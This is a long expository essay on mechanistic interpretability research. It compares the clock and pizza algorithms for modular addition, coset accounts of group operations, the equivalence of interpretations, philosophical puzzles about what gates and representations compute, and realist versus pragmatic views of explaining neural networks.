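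The pizza algorithm has a weakness that the clock algorithm lacks. When two numbers are opposite each other on the circle, like 1 and 7 on a clock face, their midpoint is the centre, which lies on the line for every sum. The pair 2 and 8 has the same midpoint but a different sum. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but some pairs come close, and the network needs its other circles to add them correctly.

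### Measuring the difference

Both networks always gave the right answer, but their logits should behave differently under the two algorithms. In the pizza algorithm, only the midpoint matters, so the same small change to either number's embedding should have the same effect on a logit. In the clock algorithm, the effect of changing one embedding depends on the other. Zhong and colleagues called the similarity of these effects gradient symmetricity, which is 100% if the effects always point in the same direction.

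The pizza algorithm also gives the correct answer a lower logit when the two numbers are nearly opposite each other, whereas the clock algorithm's logit for the correct answer doesn't depend on the distance between them. A metric called distance irrelevance measures this dependence. It is the standard deviation of the correct answers' logits among pairs with the same difference *a* − *b*, averaged over all differences and divided by the standard deviation over all pairs. It is close to 0 if the difference between the numbers explains most of the variation, as it should for the pizza algorithm.

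| Measurement | Constant attention | Learned attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy using only three circles | 91.4% | 100% |

Zhong and colleagues also isolated each circle in the network with constant attention and compared its logits with both formulas. The pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation and the clock formula about 75%. The network clearly doesn't use the clock algorithm, which correct answers alone could not have shown. The evidence that the other network does use the clock algorithm is less direct. Its low gradient symmetricity shows that it doesn't use a pure pizza algorithm, but not which alternative it uses. When the researchers isolated its circles, the logits also varied with *a* + *b*, which the clock formula doesn't predict. They suspected that the final step was imperfect.

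"The Clock and the Pizza" also describes networks trained with a mixture of constant and learned attention. As the share of learned attention increased, the measurements moved from values typical of the pizza algorithm to those typical of the clock algorithm, and some networks may have used both. So the architecture partly determined which algorithm a network learned.

However, only 34% of Zhong and colleagues' one-layer networks, and 12% or fewer of their deeper ones, placed the numbers on circles. Others arranged them on a line or a more complicated curve. The researchers left these for later study, so their comparison of two algorithms covered a minority of the networks they trained.

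They also defined the pizza algorithm by the pattern in its logits, not by the exact calculation that produces the pattern. The calculation in their trained network was more complicated than the formula above. They had therefore already chosen a level of description at which several different calculations count as pizza.

### One algorithm at a higher level

Two later papers argue that the clock and the pizza are not really rivals, but they defend different claims. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, Gavin McCracken and colleagues describe both as versions of a more general procedure based on the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets one find a number from its remainders. For example, among the numbers from 0 to 90, only 10 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. Each remainder narrows the answer to a set of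 evenly spaced numbers, called a coset, and the answer is the only number in both sets.

This can't work exactly for 59, because 59 is prime. McCracken and colleagues replace cosets with approximate cosets, which are sets of numbers close together on one of the network's circles. For example, the pizza network that Zhong and colleagues studied had three main circles, with *k* equal to 17, 3 and 44. If the right answer is 10, its neighbours are 3 and 17 on the first circle, 30 and 49 on the second, and 6 and 14 on the third. A wrong answer can be close to 10 on one circle and far from it on another. The formula cos *w*(*a* + *b* − *c*) gives the number 3 a score of 0.99 on the first circle, −0.62 on the second and 0.19 on the third, for a total of 0.56. The right answer, 10, scores 1 on each circle, for a total of 3.

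The general procedure is to choose several circles, use neurons that respond to numbers near the answer on each circle, and add up the results. It does not specify whether the network finds those numbers by multiplying or by taking absolute values. McCracken and colleagues compare the procedure to a standard graph search method, which programmers can implement with different data structures.

The description is broad, but it could have turned out to be false. McCracken and colleagues checked it in networks with one to four layers:

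- In almost all first-layer neurons, the total before ReLU closely followed a single wave in *a* plus a single wave in *b*. In networks without attention, replacing the neurons with fitted waves left the accuracy at 100%.
- They proved that a number of circles proportional to the logarithm of the number of possible answers is enough to separate the right answer from the others, and the number that networks learned did grow roughly in this way.
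- When the task used 66 numbers, networks preferred circles that correspond to exact cosets.

Networks with a single layer of neurons and no learned embeddings don't fit the predicted number of circles. They use about half as many circles as there are numbers. McCracken and colleagues found that adding either a second layer or learned embeddings greatly reduces the number of circles, but they don't know why.

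If they are right, the clock and the pizza are two ways of carrying out one general procedure. This is consistent with everything Zhong and colleagues measured, because a network that multiplies and one that takes absolute values can follow the same general procedure in different ways.

### The same disc in both networks

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, make the stronger claim that the two networks are also the same at the lower level. If attention had added the angles, as the clock algorithm requires, the first layer of neurons would receive points on a circle, and all pairs with the same sum would be at the same point. If attention had only added the embeddings, the points would fill a disc, like the midpoints in the pizza algorithm.

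To test this, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues downloaded the two trained networks that Zhong and colleagues had released. They grouped the first-layer neurons by circle and plotted their inputs. In both networks, two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variation, and the points formed a disc. Networks that received the two embeddings side by side, rather than added together, needed four dimensions, so the method can detect a difference. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues concluded that the clock is possible in theory but doesn't occur naturally.

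Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also proved that the clock's circle cannot arise in the first layer under certain assumptions. The proof adds little, because it assumes that each neuron receives one wave in *a* plus another in *b*, which already excludes the products that a clock needs. The conclusion therefore depends on the measurements, which show some exceptions. In networks with learned attention, some first-layer neurons also had a component of the kind that multiplication produces. The researchers describe attention in these networks as a weak non-linearity.

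Their own results also show differences between the two kinds of network. They recalculated Zhong and colleagues' measurements for many trained networks and found that the two kinds overlap, so neither measurement can always identify a network's type. But on a standard measure of how far apart two sets of results are, the gap between the two kinds was 0.78 for gradient symmetricity and 0.21 for distance irrelevance. Both differences were highly significant, and the first is labeled "very strong" in their table. Their conclusion that the two kinds are very close under all metrics therefore overstates the agreement.

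Both sets of measurements can be correct, because one was taken on the input to the first layer and the other on the logits. A network could add the embeddings first, as in the pizza algorithm, and also use attention to remove some of the dependence on *a* − *b*. That would explain why the network with learned attention has a disc in its first layer and a distance irrelevance of 0.85.

Measurements have settled some of the dispute. The network with constant attention uses the pizza algorithm or something very close to it, the one with learned attention is not a pure clock, and the two kinds of network differ on average in their gradients and logits. Whether they therefore use different algorithms depends on how much detail an algorithm should specify, and further measurements of these networks won't decide that.

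### Combining rearrangements

A related dispute concerns networks that learn other operations. Modular addition is one example of a mathematical group, a set of things that can be combined and undone according to certain rules. Rearrangements of a list also form a group. Doing one rearrangement and then another gives a third, which a network can learn to predict from the first two.

In 2023, Bilal Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Neel Nanda proposed that networks solve such tasks by representing each member of the group as a matrix and multiplying the matrices. This generalises the clock algorithm, since multiplying two rotation matrices adds their angles. Dashiell Stander and three colleagues later studied networks that had learned to combine rearrangements, and concluded that these networks use cosets instead. McCracken and colleagues say that Stander's team worked under the same conditions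 as Chughtai's and refuted the claim that networks generally use matrices. McCracken and colleagues are not neutral, because their own theory is built on cosets.

An algorithm based on cosets could combine two rearrangements by narrowing down the possible results. Suppose the first rearrangement moves item 1 to place 3, and the second moves whatever is in place 3 to place 2. The combination then moves item 1 to place 2. All the rearrangements that do this form a coset, so the answer must be in that coset. Similar facts about the other items narrow it down to a single rearrangement.

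One can also write a rearrangement as a matrix of 0s and 1s, with a 1 in row 2 and column 1 if item 1 moves to place 2. Each entry then records whether the rearrangement belongs to a particular coset, and multiplying two matrices gives the same information about the combined rearrangement. Evidence that a network represents these matrices would therefore also be evidence that it represents the cosets. The two accounts may still differ on which calculation a trained network performs on the entries, but this overlap shows how careful researchers could study the same kind of network and reach different conclusions.

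Wilson Wu and three colleagues addressed this problem in a 2024 paper, *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*. A unified account would need to explain why the evidence seemed to support an account based on matrices in one study and one based on cosets in the other. Verifying it would require more than showing that it fits, because both earlier accounts had seemed to fit.

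McCracken and colleagues conjectured in 2025 that approximate cosets explain what networks learn for every group. They had tested only modular addition, and relied on Stander and colleagues for rearrangements. Modular addition with a prime number of elements has very little internal structure and rearrangements have a great deal, and nobody in this exchange had tested the conjecture on the groups in between.

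### When two interpretations are equivalent

All these disputes would be easier to settle if researchers agreed on when two interpretations are the same. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Alan Sun and Mariya Toneva propose that two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. They speak of interpretations rather than algorithms because an interpretation depends on a chosen level of abstraction. They argue that defining equivalence without specifying a level has absurd consequences.

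Once someone has chosen the level, their definition determines how many interpretations the clock and pizza networks have. At the level of McCracken and colleagues' general procedure, there is one, which both kinds of network implement. At the level of individual steps, there are two, because a network that takes absolute values and never multiplies implements the pizza but not the clock.

Nobody can list every network that implements an interpretation, so Sun and Toneva use samples to estimate whether two networks share one. They make altered copies of the first network by changing only parts that don't contribute to the behavior. They then check whether the first network's activations are closer to those of an altered copy or to those of the second network. If the two networks share an interpretation, the copy and the second network should each be closer about half the time. Their score,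 congruity, is 1 in that case and 0 if the copy is always closer. The method doesn't require knowing what the interpretation is.

They tested it on networks that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six programs, turned them into transformers and made 100 variants of each. Four of the programs sort the list first, and the other two count to find duplicates. Congruity was high between networks with the same program. It averaged 0.43 between networks with different sorting programs, and 0.01 between networks that sort and networks that count. The 0.43 makes sense because two sorting programs are alike at a coarse level but differ at a finer one.

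Sun and Toneva also compared language models on the name task. Average congruity was 0.73 within the Pythia family and 0.92 within the GPT-2 family, but only 0.13 between the two. This agrees with earlier studies in which researchers identified the circuits directly and found one circuit across the Pythia models and a different one in GPT-2. If the method is reliable, researchers could interpret a small Pythia model and apply the result to one many times its size.

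The method compares activations using linear transformations, so two networks could run the same algorithm and still get a low score if one of them encodes its variables non-linearly. It also requires researchers to correctly identify which parts don't matter. Overdetermination makes that difficult, because a backup pathway can look irrelevant until something else fails.

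## What the variables in an interpretation stand for

Two researchers can agree about every cause and effect inside a network and still interpret its parts differently. One might say that a direction in activation space stands for an animal, and the other that it stands for the word for that animal. Some of these disagreements are only about notation, while others are about what the network does. Philosophers have mostly studied the problem in a much simpler system, a single logic gate.

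### One gate, two functions

Dewhurst, in *Rejecting the Received View*, discusses a gate with two inputs and one output, each at either 0 or 5 volts. The output is at 5 volts only when both inputs are. The table shows everything the gate does, with two ways of reading the voltages as digits:

| Inputs | Output | Reading 5 V as 1 and 0 V as 0 | Reading 0 V as 1 and 5 V as 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 V, 0 V | 0 V | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
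| 0 V, 5 V | 0 V | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| 5 V, 0 V | 0 V | 1, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| 5 V, 5 V | 5 V | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |

Suppose a gate outputs 5 volts when both inputs are 5 volts, and 0 volts otherwise. If 5 volts stands for 1 and 0 volts for 0, the gate outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1, so it computes AND. If 0 volts stands for 1 and 5 volts for 0, the same gate outputs 1 when at least one input is 1, so it computes OR. *Mechanistic Computational Individuation without Biting the Bullet* (2019) calls this the indeterminacy of computation. It is more troubling than Searle's claim that a wall implements a word processor, because nobody disputes that the gate has a reliable causal structure.

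Still, anyone who knows about the swap can convert one description into the other. A device with three levels is harder to deal with. Shagrir imagines a nerve cell that detects brown cows. One channel sends it a high voltage (50–100 millivolts) if there is something brown in view, and another does the same if there is a cow. Otherwise the voltage is below 50, but it may be either middling (25–50) or low (0–25). The cell responds like this:

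| | Cow channel low | Cow channel middling | Cow channel high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown channel low | Low | Middling | Middling |
| Brown channel middling | Middling | Middling | Middling |
| Brown channel high | Middling | Middling | High |

The cell computes AND if only high voltages count as 1, and OR if middling voltages count as 1 too. Higher voltages count as 1 in both readings, so swapping 0 and 1 doesn't turn one into the other. When the brown channel is middling and the cow channel is high, the inputs are 0 and 1 and the output is 0 under the first reading, while all three are 1 under the second. Both readings are correct, even when someone forces a channel to a new voltage.

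The readings don't contradict each other, because each leaves out a distinction that the other keeps. The full table contains both, just as a three-valued description could replace the rival gates that Méloux and colleagues found for one neuron in their XOR network. But the table doesn't show which function explains how the cell detects brown cows, which is what Shagrir wants to know.

### What could settle the function

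Dewhurst thinks that nothing settles whether the two-voltage gate computes AND or OR. On his view it computes neither, only what the two readings have in common. The gate handles two types of digit, and it outputs one of them only when both inputs are of that type. He also says that two internally identical machines, one used to play chess and the other to predict the stock market, perform the same computation and that people merely use them differently.

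The philosopher Mark Sprevak objected that this contradicts what computer scientists say about gates. Dewhurst replied that theorists can overrule the experts if they have an independent reason. A more serious problem is that the common structure may not distinguish gates that behave differently. A second gate might output 0 volts only when both inputs are at 0 volts. Like the first gate, it outputs one type of digit only when both inputs are of that type. By this description the two gates are alike, yet swapping them inside a computer would break it. Dewhurst can reply that they differ because 5 volts is the same digit for every gate in the computer. That seems right, but then what a gate computes depends partly on what surrounds it.

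Shagrir and Sprevak think that what a system's states stand for determines which function it computes. In the brown-cow cell, voltages above 50 stand for the presence of something brown, a cow or a brown cow, so the cell computes AND. For Shagrir, only the mathematical side of the meaning matters, so a black-dog cell with the same voltages would compute the same function, because it would also pick out what belongs to both of two sets. According to Dewhurst, Sprevak argues that people recognise an electrical calculator and a marble one as doing the same sum because their inputs and outputs stand for the same numbers.

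The drawback of this answer, as Hutto et al. note, is that it implies nothing can compute without representing something. Many philosophers had hoped to explain meaning in terms of computation, and Gualtiero Piccinini objected that this implication makes their explanations circular. Shagrir accepts that those explanations fail, but he thinks a theory of meaning could appeal to causes or biological functions instead.

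Dewhurst's own objection is that meaning depends on an observer. He adapts Daniel Dennett's example of a vending machine built for American quarters that also accepts Panamanian quarter-balboas, which have the same size, shape and weight. Either coin switches on the same internal state, and whether that state represents a quarter or a balboa depends on things outside the machine, such as which country it is in. Dewhurst concludes that what the state represents is relative to an external observer. But this doesn't follow, because the country the machine is in doesn't depend on how anyone interprets the machine. The example shows only that meaning can depend on the machine's surroundings.

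Perhaps a component's surroundings can settle its function without any mention of meaning. *Computation without Representation* (Piccinini, 2008) holds that functional properties identify computational states, and that an explanation of the mechanism can specify those properties in non-semantic terms. Suppose the brown-cow cell's output goes to a muscle that contracts only above 50 millivolts. The muscle then responds the same way to low and middling outputs, so the cell's contribution is AND. If the muscle instead contracts above 25 millivolts, the contribution is OR.

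This works well unless the cell drives two muscles with different thresholds, in which case it contributes both functions. It also doesn't rule out the original swap. The surroundings can determine which voltages to group together, but not which group to call 1. If someone exchanges 0 and 1 throughout the system, so that a contraction counts as 0, every AND becomes an OR and the description is as accurate as before.

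### What a network's inputs and outputs settle

Researchers know exactly what surrounds each component in an artificial network. Later layers correspond to the muscle, and researchers can check which differences in a component's activations affect them. In the hand-built network for the two-pairs task, for example, two objects can differ in two ways, but later neurons respond identically to both because they use only the sum of *P*₁ and *P*₂. Grouping both under "different" therefore has a basis beyond the analyst's preference.

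An analyst cannot relabel all of GPT-2's variables at once, because the token "Mary" has to remain "Mary" in both the input and the output. The analyst can still relabel inner variables, but this is as harmless as swapping "same" and "different" in the two-pairs algorithm. Suppose a network computes *m* = *a* AND *b*, then outputs *m* AND *c*. Another analyst could define *n* as the opposite of *m*, so that *n* = (NOT *a*) OR (NOT *b*) and the output is *c* AND NOT *n*. With the inputs and outputs fixed, the choice between AND and OR for an inner gate is a choice of notation.

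What the tokens themselves stand for is a separate question. Geiger and colleagues assume that a system's inputs and outputs already have meanings, and ask only how the variables in between get theirs. Examining the inside of a network can't show that this assumption is true. In a case like Dewhurst's pair of machines, if someone replaced every token in a set of chess records, one for one, with a token about the stock market, training on the new records from the same starting weights would produce the same network.

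After this kind of replacement, a variable can still be said to hold the name that occurs once, at least if "name" means a certain set of tokens, but not to stand for a person. Ordinary experiments can often decide between meanings, though. In the sentences that Wang and colleagues started with, the name that occurs once always belongs to the person who receives the drink. When they repeated both names, the recipient's name no longer occurred only once, and GPT-2 small made many more mistakes. This suggests that the model's answers depended on repetition rather than on who receives what.

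### Information, use and mistakes

Carrying information about something is not enough to represent it. Geiger and colleagues give three criteria, which they summarise from a 2023 paper by one of them, Jacqueline Harding. A component *R* represents a property *P* in a given task if:

1. *R* carries information about *P*;
2. the system uses that information to do the task; and
3. *R* can misrepresent *P*.

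The second criterion excludes the neuron in *Parasite Features* that records gender but affects nothing. The third captures the idea that representations can be wrong, which excludes tree rings. They carry information about a tree's age, but a missing ring is not an error.

Geiger and colleagues apply the criteria to *B*₂, the variable that compares the second pair in the two-pairs task. They suppose that the second pair are faces and that *P* is the property of showing the same expression. *B*₂ carries information about *P* because it is 1 exactly when the expressions match. The algorithm uses this information, since the right answer depends on it. *B*₂ can also be wrong. If both faces are smiling and someone sets *B*₂ to 0, it has the value for different expressions, and the answer will be wrong if *B*₁ is right.

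They suggest that the parts of a network that correspond to *B*₂ inherit its meaning. In the hand-built network, these are *P*₃ and *P*₄, which are both 0 when the faces match. If the first pair also matches, forcing *P*₄ to 1 raises the output from 0 to 0.01, and the network wrongly answers no.

In trained networks, it is harder to say which part has the meaning. After a rotation, it may be a set of points in activation space, as the philosopher Nicholas Shea has suggested. For the circuit *M*\*, Geiger and colleagues concluded that even a set of points is not enough. They identify the representation of "same" with the operations that would put the circuit into the corresponding state. This is very different from what most researchers mean when they say that a head represents something.

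### When an exception counts as a mistake

An experimenter can easily produce a misrepresentation by forcing a variable to the wrong value. A more interesting question is whether a network makes such mistakes on its own. For example, a network might compare two faces, each with one of ten expressions, and handle 99 of the 100 possible pairs correctly. But when a smile is followed by a smirk, it enters the state that normally goes with matching faces and gives the wrong answer. The obvious explanation is that it misrepresented the two expressions as the same.

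However, a different algorithm describes this network better. Its variable is 1 if the expressions match or if a smile comes before a smirk, and it agrees with the network's internal state on all 100 pairs, while "same expression" agrees on only 99. Under this algorithm, the state was correct about the smile and the smirk, because it stands for a longer property that covers them. Adding the mistaken case to the property in this way can turn any mistake into a correct representation of something more complicated.

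An analyst can therefore say that the network misrepresented the faces only by preferring the algorithm with slightly lower interchange-intervention accuracy. Geiger and colleagues point out that, by their definition, a network like this strictly speaking implements only the algorithm with the exception built in.

They suggest two reasons for preferring the simpler algorithm anyway. First, a larger system may treat the wrong answer as an error and correct it, so the simpler algorithm is an ideal that the network moves towards. Second, simpler algorithms may make better predictions. Both reasons can be tested. If the exception is an error, further training on the task should tend to remove it. The second reason can be tested by giving the network an eleventh expression, because "same expression" specifies what the network should do with it and a list of exceptions doesn't.

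These experiments won't settle every case, because nothing determines how many exceptions a label can have and still be correct. If the network confused 30 of the 90 pairs that differ, it might be comparing mouth shapes rather than comparing expressions and making 30 mistakes. Haklay and colleagues checked a supposed "previous-token" head, and few people would call it a real previous-token head that is usually wrong.

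### Better and worse labels

Researchers replaced one pair of labels with another in the Othello network. Kenneth Li and colleagues had labelled the pieces "black" and "white", and needed a non-linear probe to detect them. Neel Nanda and colleagues were able to use a linear probe by labelling the pieces "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move.

A little algebra shows why the labels behave differently. Let *c* be 1 for a black piece and −1 for a white one, and let *t* be 1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. Then the piece's owner is *m* = *ct*, which is 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and its colour is *c* = *mt*. If the network stores *m* and *t* in separate directions, recovering *c* means multiplying them, which a linear probe can't do. The network's input contains only the squares that the players chose, not the colours, so "black" can only stand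 for "the player who moved first".

An intervention can test whether the direction that the linear probe found holds a piece's colour or its owner. The test uses two games in which the same square holds a black piece, but black is about to move in one and white in the other. If the direction holds the colour, swapping the value along it between the games should change nothing, because the piece is black in both. If it holds the owner, the swap should move the piece to the other side in the model's representation of the board, and the model should predict different legal moves. In a related experiment, Nanda and his colleagues controlled the model's moves by pushing its activations along these directions.

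So the better label was discovered, but only if we limit which translations are allowed. The pairs (*c*, *t*) and (*m*, *t*) contain the same information, because each can be worked out from the other. If non-linear translations are allowed, an analyst can treat colour as the variable, work out the owner from colour and turn, and predict the same moves. "Mine" and "yours" are preferable because legal moves depend on ownership, and later layers can use it more easily in this form. The outputs also fix which label goes with which value, because a new piece in Othello has to trap the opponent's pieces and not one's own. Nothing in these results supports the suggestion in "mine" that the network has a point of view, since "belongs to whoever moves next" fits them equally well.

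Other labels depended on which texts the researchers examined. In 2021, Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues studied the sentences that most strongly activated particular neurons in BERT. The top sentences from one dataset often shared an obvious theme, but the top sentences for the same neuron from another dataset could share a different one. They found the same effect for directions in BERT's activation space. This problem differs from the instability of sparse autoencoders, where a new training run produces different directions, because here the neuron stayed the same and only its apparent meaning changed. Bolukbasi and colleagues attributed this to the shape of the activation space and the narrow range of sentences in each dataset. Each label may have described its own sentences correctly, but a second dataset refuted it as a claim about the neuron.

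### A global workspace in Claude

Some names imply a whole theory. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) use the neuroscience term "global workspace" for something they found in Claude, Anthropic's family of language models. According to global workspace theory, many specialised processes in the brain run in parallel without our awareness. Information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a shared workspace of limited capacity that many other processes can read.

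Their method finds a direction for each token in the vocabulary. For each layer, they calculate

*J* = average of ∂*h*′/∂*h*,

where *h* is the residual stream at that layer and *h*′ is the residual stream at the last layer, at the same position or a later one. *J* records how small changes in *h* affect *h*′, averaged over positions in 1,000 texts. Multiplying *h* by *J*, and then applying the model's usual final steps, gives every token a score. A token's direction is the one that, on average, makes the model more likely to produce that token now or later.

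Each direction is therefore named after a word, but it could stand for either the word or the thing the word refers to. Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, in Chinese, for the opposite of "small". The English word "big" was among the highest-scoring words in the middle layers. When they swapped the directions for "big" and "bigger" with those for "long" and "longer", the answer changed from the Chinese word for "big" to the Chinese word for "long". So these directions do more than make the model likely to produce an English word.

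The names of other directions are less certain. Swaps between number words often failed, and Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model may handle small numbers elsewhere, or that its working representation of a number may not align with the direction for the number's name.

Their larger claim rests on measurements like these:

| Measurement | What it suggests about a workspace |
|---|---|
| Asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the model answered 6 instead of 8 after a swap of "spider" for "ant". Swaps of this kind worked on 70% of 50 questions for Sonnet 4.5. | It holds intermediate steps of reasoning. |
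| The same swap, such as "France" for "China", could change the answers to questions about capitals, languages and continents. Across four kinds of concept, 76 of 192 swaps worked. | Many processes can read its contents. |
| After a swap of "Spanish" for "French", the model called a Spanish passage French but still continued it in Spanish. | Automatic processing doesn't depend on it. |
| About 25 of the directions were typically active at once, and they explained no more than 10% of the variation in activations. | It has limited room. |

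Everything in the left column would be just as true or false under any other name. Anthropic invited a commentary from Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped to develop the brain theory. Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* credits their model with inspiring much of the work. In the abstract of *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) call what Gurnee and colleagues found a "reportable subframe" in a band of intermediate layers, but this description doesn't settle the question in their title.

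The borrowed name led to a new prediction. In the brain theory, information enters the workspace suddenly, and one interpretation of an ambiguous input wins. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by replacing a country's name with a mixture of the input activations for two countries. In early layers, the activations varied smoothly with the proportions of the mixture. From about 38% of the way through the network, they stayed close to one country or the other and switched sharply between them. This measurement didn't use the token directions, so it is partly independent evidence that something changes at that depth. But a network might settle on one country for reasons unrelated to a workspace, and Gurnee and colleagues leave open whether the competition resembles the brain's.

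Gurnee and colleagues also list ways in which Claude doesn't fit the theory. It has no obviously separate input processors, and information passes through the layers once for each token instead of circulating in loops. Whether Claude has a global workspace therefore depends on which features a workspace must have. Gurnee and colleagues call representations "workspace-like" if the model can report them, control them, reason with them and use them flexibly, and if its automatic processing doesn't rely on them. By that definition, the claim is testable and the evidence for it is fairly good. If a workspace needs recurrent loops, the same evidence counts against the claim. Further measurements of Claude can't settle which definition to use. The title of Anthropic's public summary, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), omits the "-like". Gurnee and colleagues take no position on how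 any of this relates to subjective experience, and the word "workspace" is not evidence that Claude has it.

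## Realist, pragmatic and observer-relative views of interpretations

Realists think a network has a mechanism that a correct interpretation describes, so interpretations are discovered. Pragmatists judge an interpretation by how well it answers people's questions about the network. Defenders of Searle accept that researchers find causal patterns, but deny that a pattern is a computation until someone treats it as one. Several positions lie between these, and most of the disagreement is about what to say when two interpretations both succeed.

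### The network's own explanation

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, defend a form of realism that they call the Explanatory View Hypothesis. It holds that neural networks contain implicit explanations of their behavior, which researchers can extract and understand. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Trained networks often give correct answers on data they were not trained on.
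2. They can do this only because training has built regularities of the data into their internal structure.
3. An ideal description of how that structure turns inputs into outputs would explain the behavior. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this the network's ur-explanation.
4. A researcher's explanation is therefore right or wrong about something. It is faithful to the extent that it matches the ur-explanation.

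To be faithful in this sense, an explanation must give the same outputs as the network and intermediate values that closely match the network's activations at each layer, over some stated set of inputs.

They define mechanistic interpretability as the search for explanations that meet four conditions:

- Model-level: the explanation is about the neural network itself, and not about a larger system that adds prompts, tools or a way of choosing words.
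- Ontic: it refers to real things. "The aether pushed the bottle, and the bottle pushed the pen off the desk" describes a chain of causes, but there is no aether.
- Causal-mechanistic: it goes from cause to effect without gaps. "All metals expand when heated" only cites a law, whereas a mechanistic explanation describes how heated atoms vibrate more and move apart.
- Falsifiable: evidence could show that it is wrong.

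Ayonrinde and Jaburi support their realism by adapting a "no miracles" argument from the philosophy of science, the argument that the success of our best theories would be a miracle if they were not at least roughly true. They argue that because networks succeed at Go, language and programming, their internal structure probably corresponds to something in the world. They also argue that if a researcher's explanation correctly predicts a network's activations layer by layer, including under intervention, it probably comes close to the ur-explanation.

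The second use works only if a wrong explanation is unlikely to succeed. Sutter and colleagues proved that a wrong explanation is nearly guaranteed to succeed when translations are unrestricted, so a perfect score in that case is weak evidence. Success with a simple translation on unfamiliar inputs is better evidence. The number of wrong explanations also matters. Suppose one candidate in 1,000 is right, and a test passes the right one and 5% of the others. About 50 wrong candidates pass, so a candidate that passes has only a 2% chance of being right. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that an earlier formal version of the no-miracles argument ignored base rates like this one, and they cite a version that accounts for them. But nobody knows the base rate for explanations of networks.

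Ayonrinde and Jaburi also conclude that the ur-explanation is unique, but this doesn't follow. If two explanations succeed equally well, the no-miracles argument supports both. We can't use the definition of faithfulness to choose between them either, because comparing an algorithm's variable with thousands of activations already requires a mapping.

A complete record of a network's arithmetic on an input matches its activations perfectly. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this the straightforward explanation and set it aside as neither concise nor illuminating. To give a shorter explanation, researchers have to decide what to leave out. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that the best explanation depends on the interpreter's concepts and goals, and quote Dmitry Vaintrob's remark that one can interpret a network only "at a given scale of precision".

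The four-part definition withstands these challenges because it allows more than one explanation to qualify. Accounts at different levels of detail can all meet its conditions, and so can accounts of two pathways that are each sufficient for a behavior. Rival algorithms are harder to accommodate because the ontic condition should exclude at least one of them. But Ayonrinde and Jaburi admit that there may be no direct test of whether a feature is real, which is why they turned to the no-miracles argument. A realist could more defensibly claim that a network has one causal structure and that many descriptions of it are true.

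Their example of a faithful explanation is the clock, Nanda and colleagues' account of how networks do modular addition. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues later argued that trained networks don't use the clock. This casts doubt on the example but not on realism, since the account can be mistaken only if there is a fact about how the networks do the addition.

Realism also allows for mechanisms that nobody could ever understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture that such mechanisms play little or no part in what networks do, and call this the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. They offer no argument for it and invite others to prove or refute it.

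### Explanations as surrogate models

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats an explanation as a surrogate model, a simpler model that people can use to answer questions about a network. The case for this view is that people want explanations for different purposes, such as predicting a network's answers or changing them, and a simplified model can be good for one purpose and bad for another, so no explanation is best for everything. But once someone has chosen a purpose, facts about the network determine how well each explanation serves it.

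Choosing a purpose means choosing three things:

- the queries, which are questions about what the network does, with or without interventions, and how much weight each one gets;
- the admissible explanations, for example all circuits or all linear probes;
- a measure of error, which compares an explanation's answer with the network's.

The score of an explanation *e* is its expected error,

*L*(*e*) = average over queries *q* of *D*(network's answer to *q*, *e*'s answer to *q*),

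where *D* is the measure of error. Interchange-intervention accuracy is 1 − *L* if the queries are interchange interventions, all equally likely, and each wrong prediction counts as an error of 1.

The small network with a dormant neuron shows how much the choices matter. Its hidden neurons are *h*₁ = *x*, *h*₂ = 0 and *h*₃ = *x*, and its output is 2*h*₂ + *h*₃. Here are three explanations of the output and their answers to three queries, with 1 as the base input and 5 as the source:

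| Query | Network | "It equals *h*₁ + *h*₂" | "It equals *h*₃" | "It equals 2*h*₂ + *h*₃" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run the base | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Swap the sum *h*₁ + *h*₂ | 5 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Swap *h*₃ | 5 | 1 | 5 | 5 |

Suppose that the analyst admits only the first two explanations. If the only query is the swap of the sum, the first explanation has the lower error. If it is the swap of *h*₃, the second does. If all three queries count equally, each explanation has an error of 1/3. An error that large in the best admissible explanation suggests that the analyst has admitted too few explanations, and the third does answer all three queries correctly.

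*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* is right to call interpretation an "objective inference problem" once someone has fixed the three ingredients, in the sense that nobody then chooses the numbers in this table. Several explanations may still tie, and the paper recommends reporting all of them instead of picking one. Asking fewer questions can't break a tie between explanations that answer every question correctly, and it may let more explanations join the tie. Admitting fewer explanations can break the tie, but the result then depends on an assumption about which explanations to admit.

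Pragmatism has trouble with an explanation that does best only because the researcher chose a narrow set of queries. If a researcher asks only about swaps of the sum, "it equals *h*₁ + *h*₂" has no errors, although the value of *x* normally reaches the output through *h*₃. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* concedes that its framework doesn't stop researchers from choosing a task that favors their own explanation, and asks only that they report the choice. A pragmatist can add that anyone who wants to know how the network normally works should ask about *h*₃ too. That is good advice, but it implies that some sets of questions reveal more of the mechanism than others, which is much of what realists believe. The paper argues that realists also need evidence that singles out one algorithm, but it doesn't reject realism.

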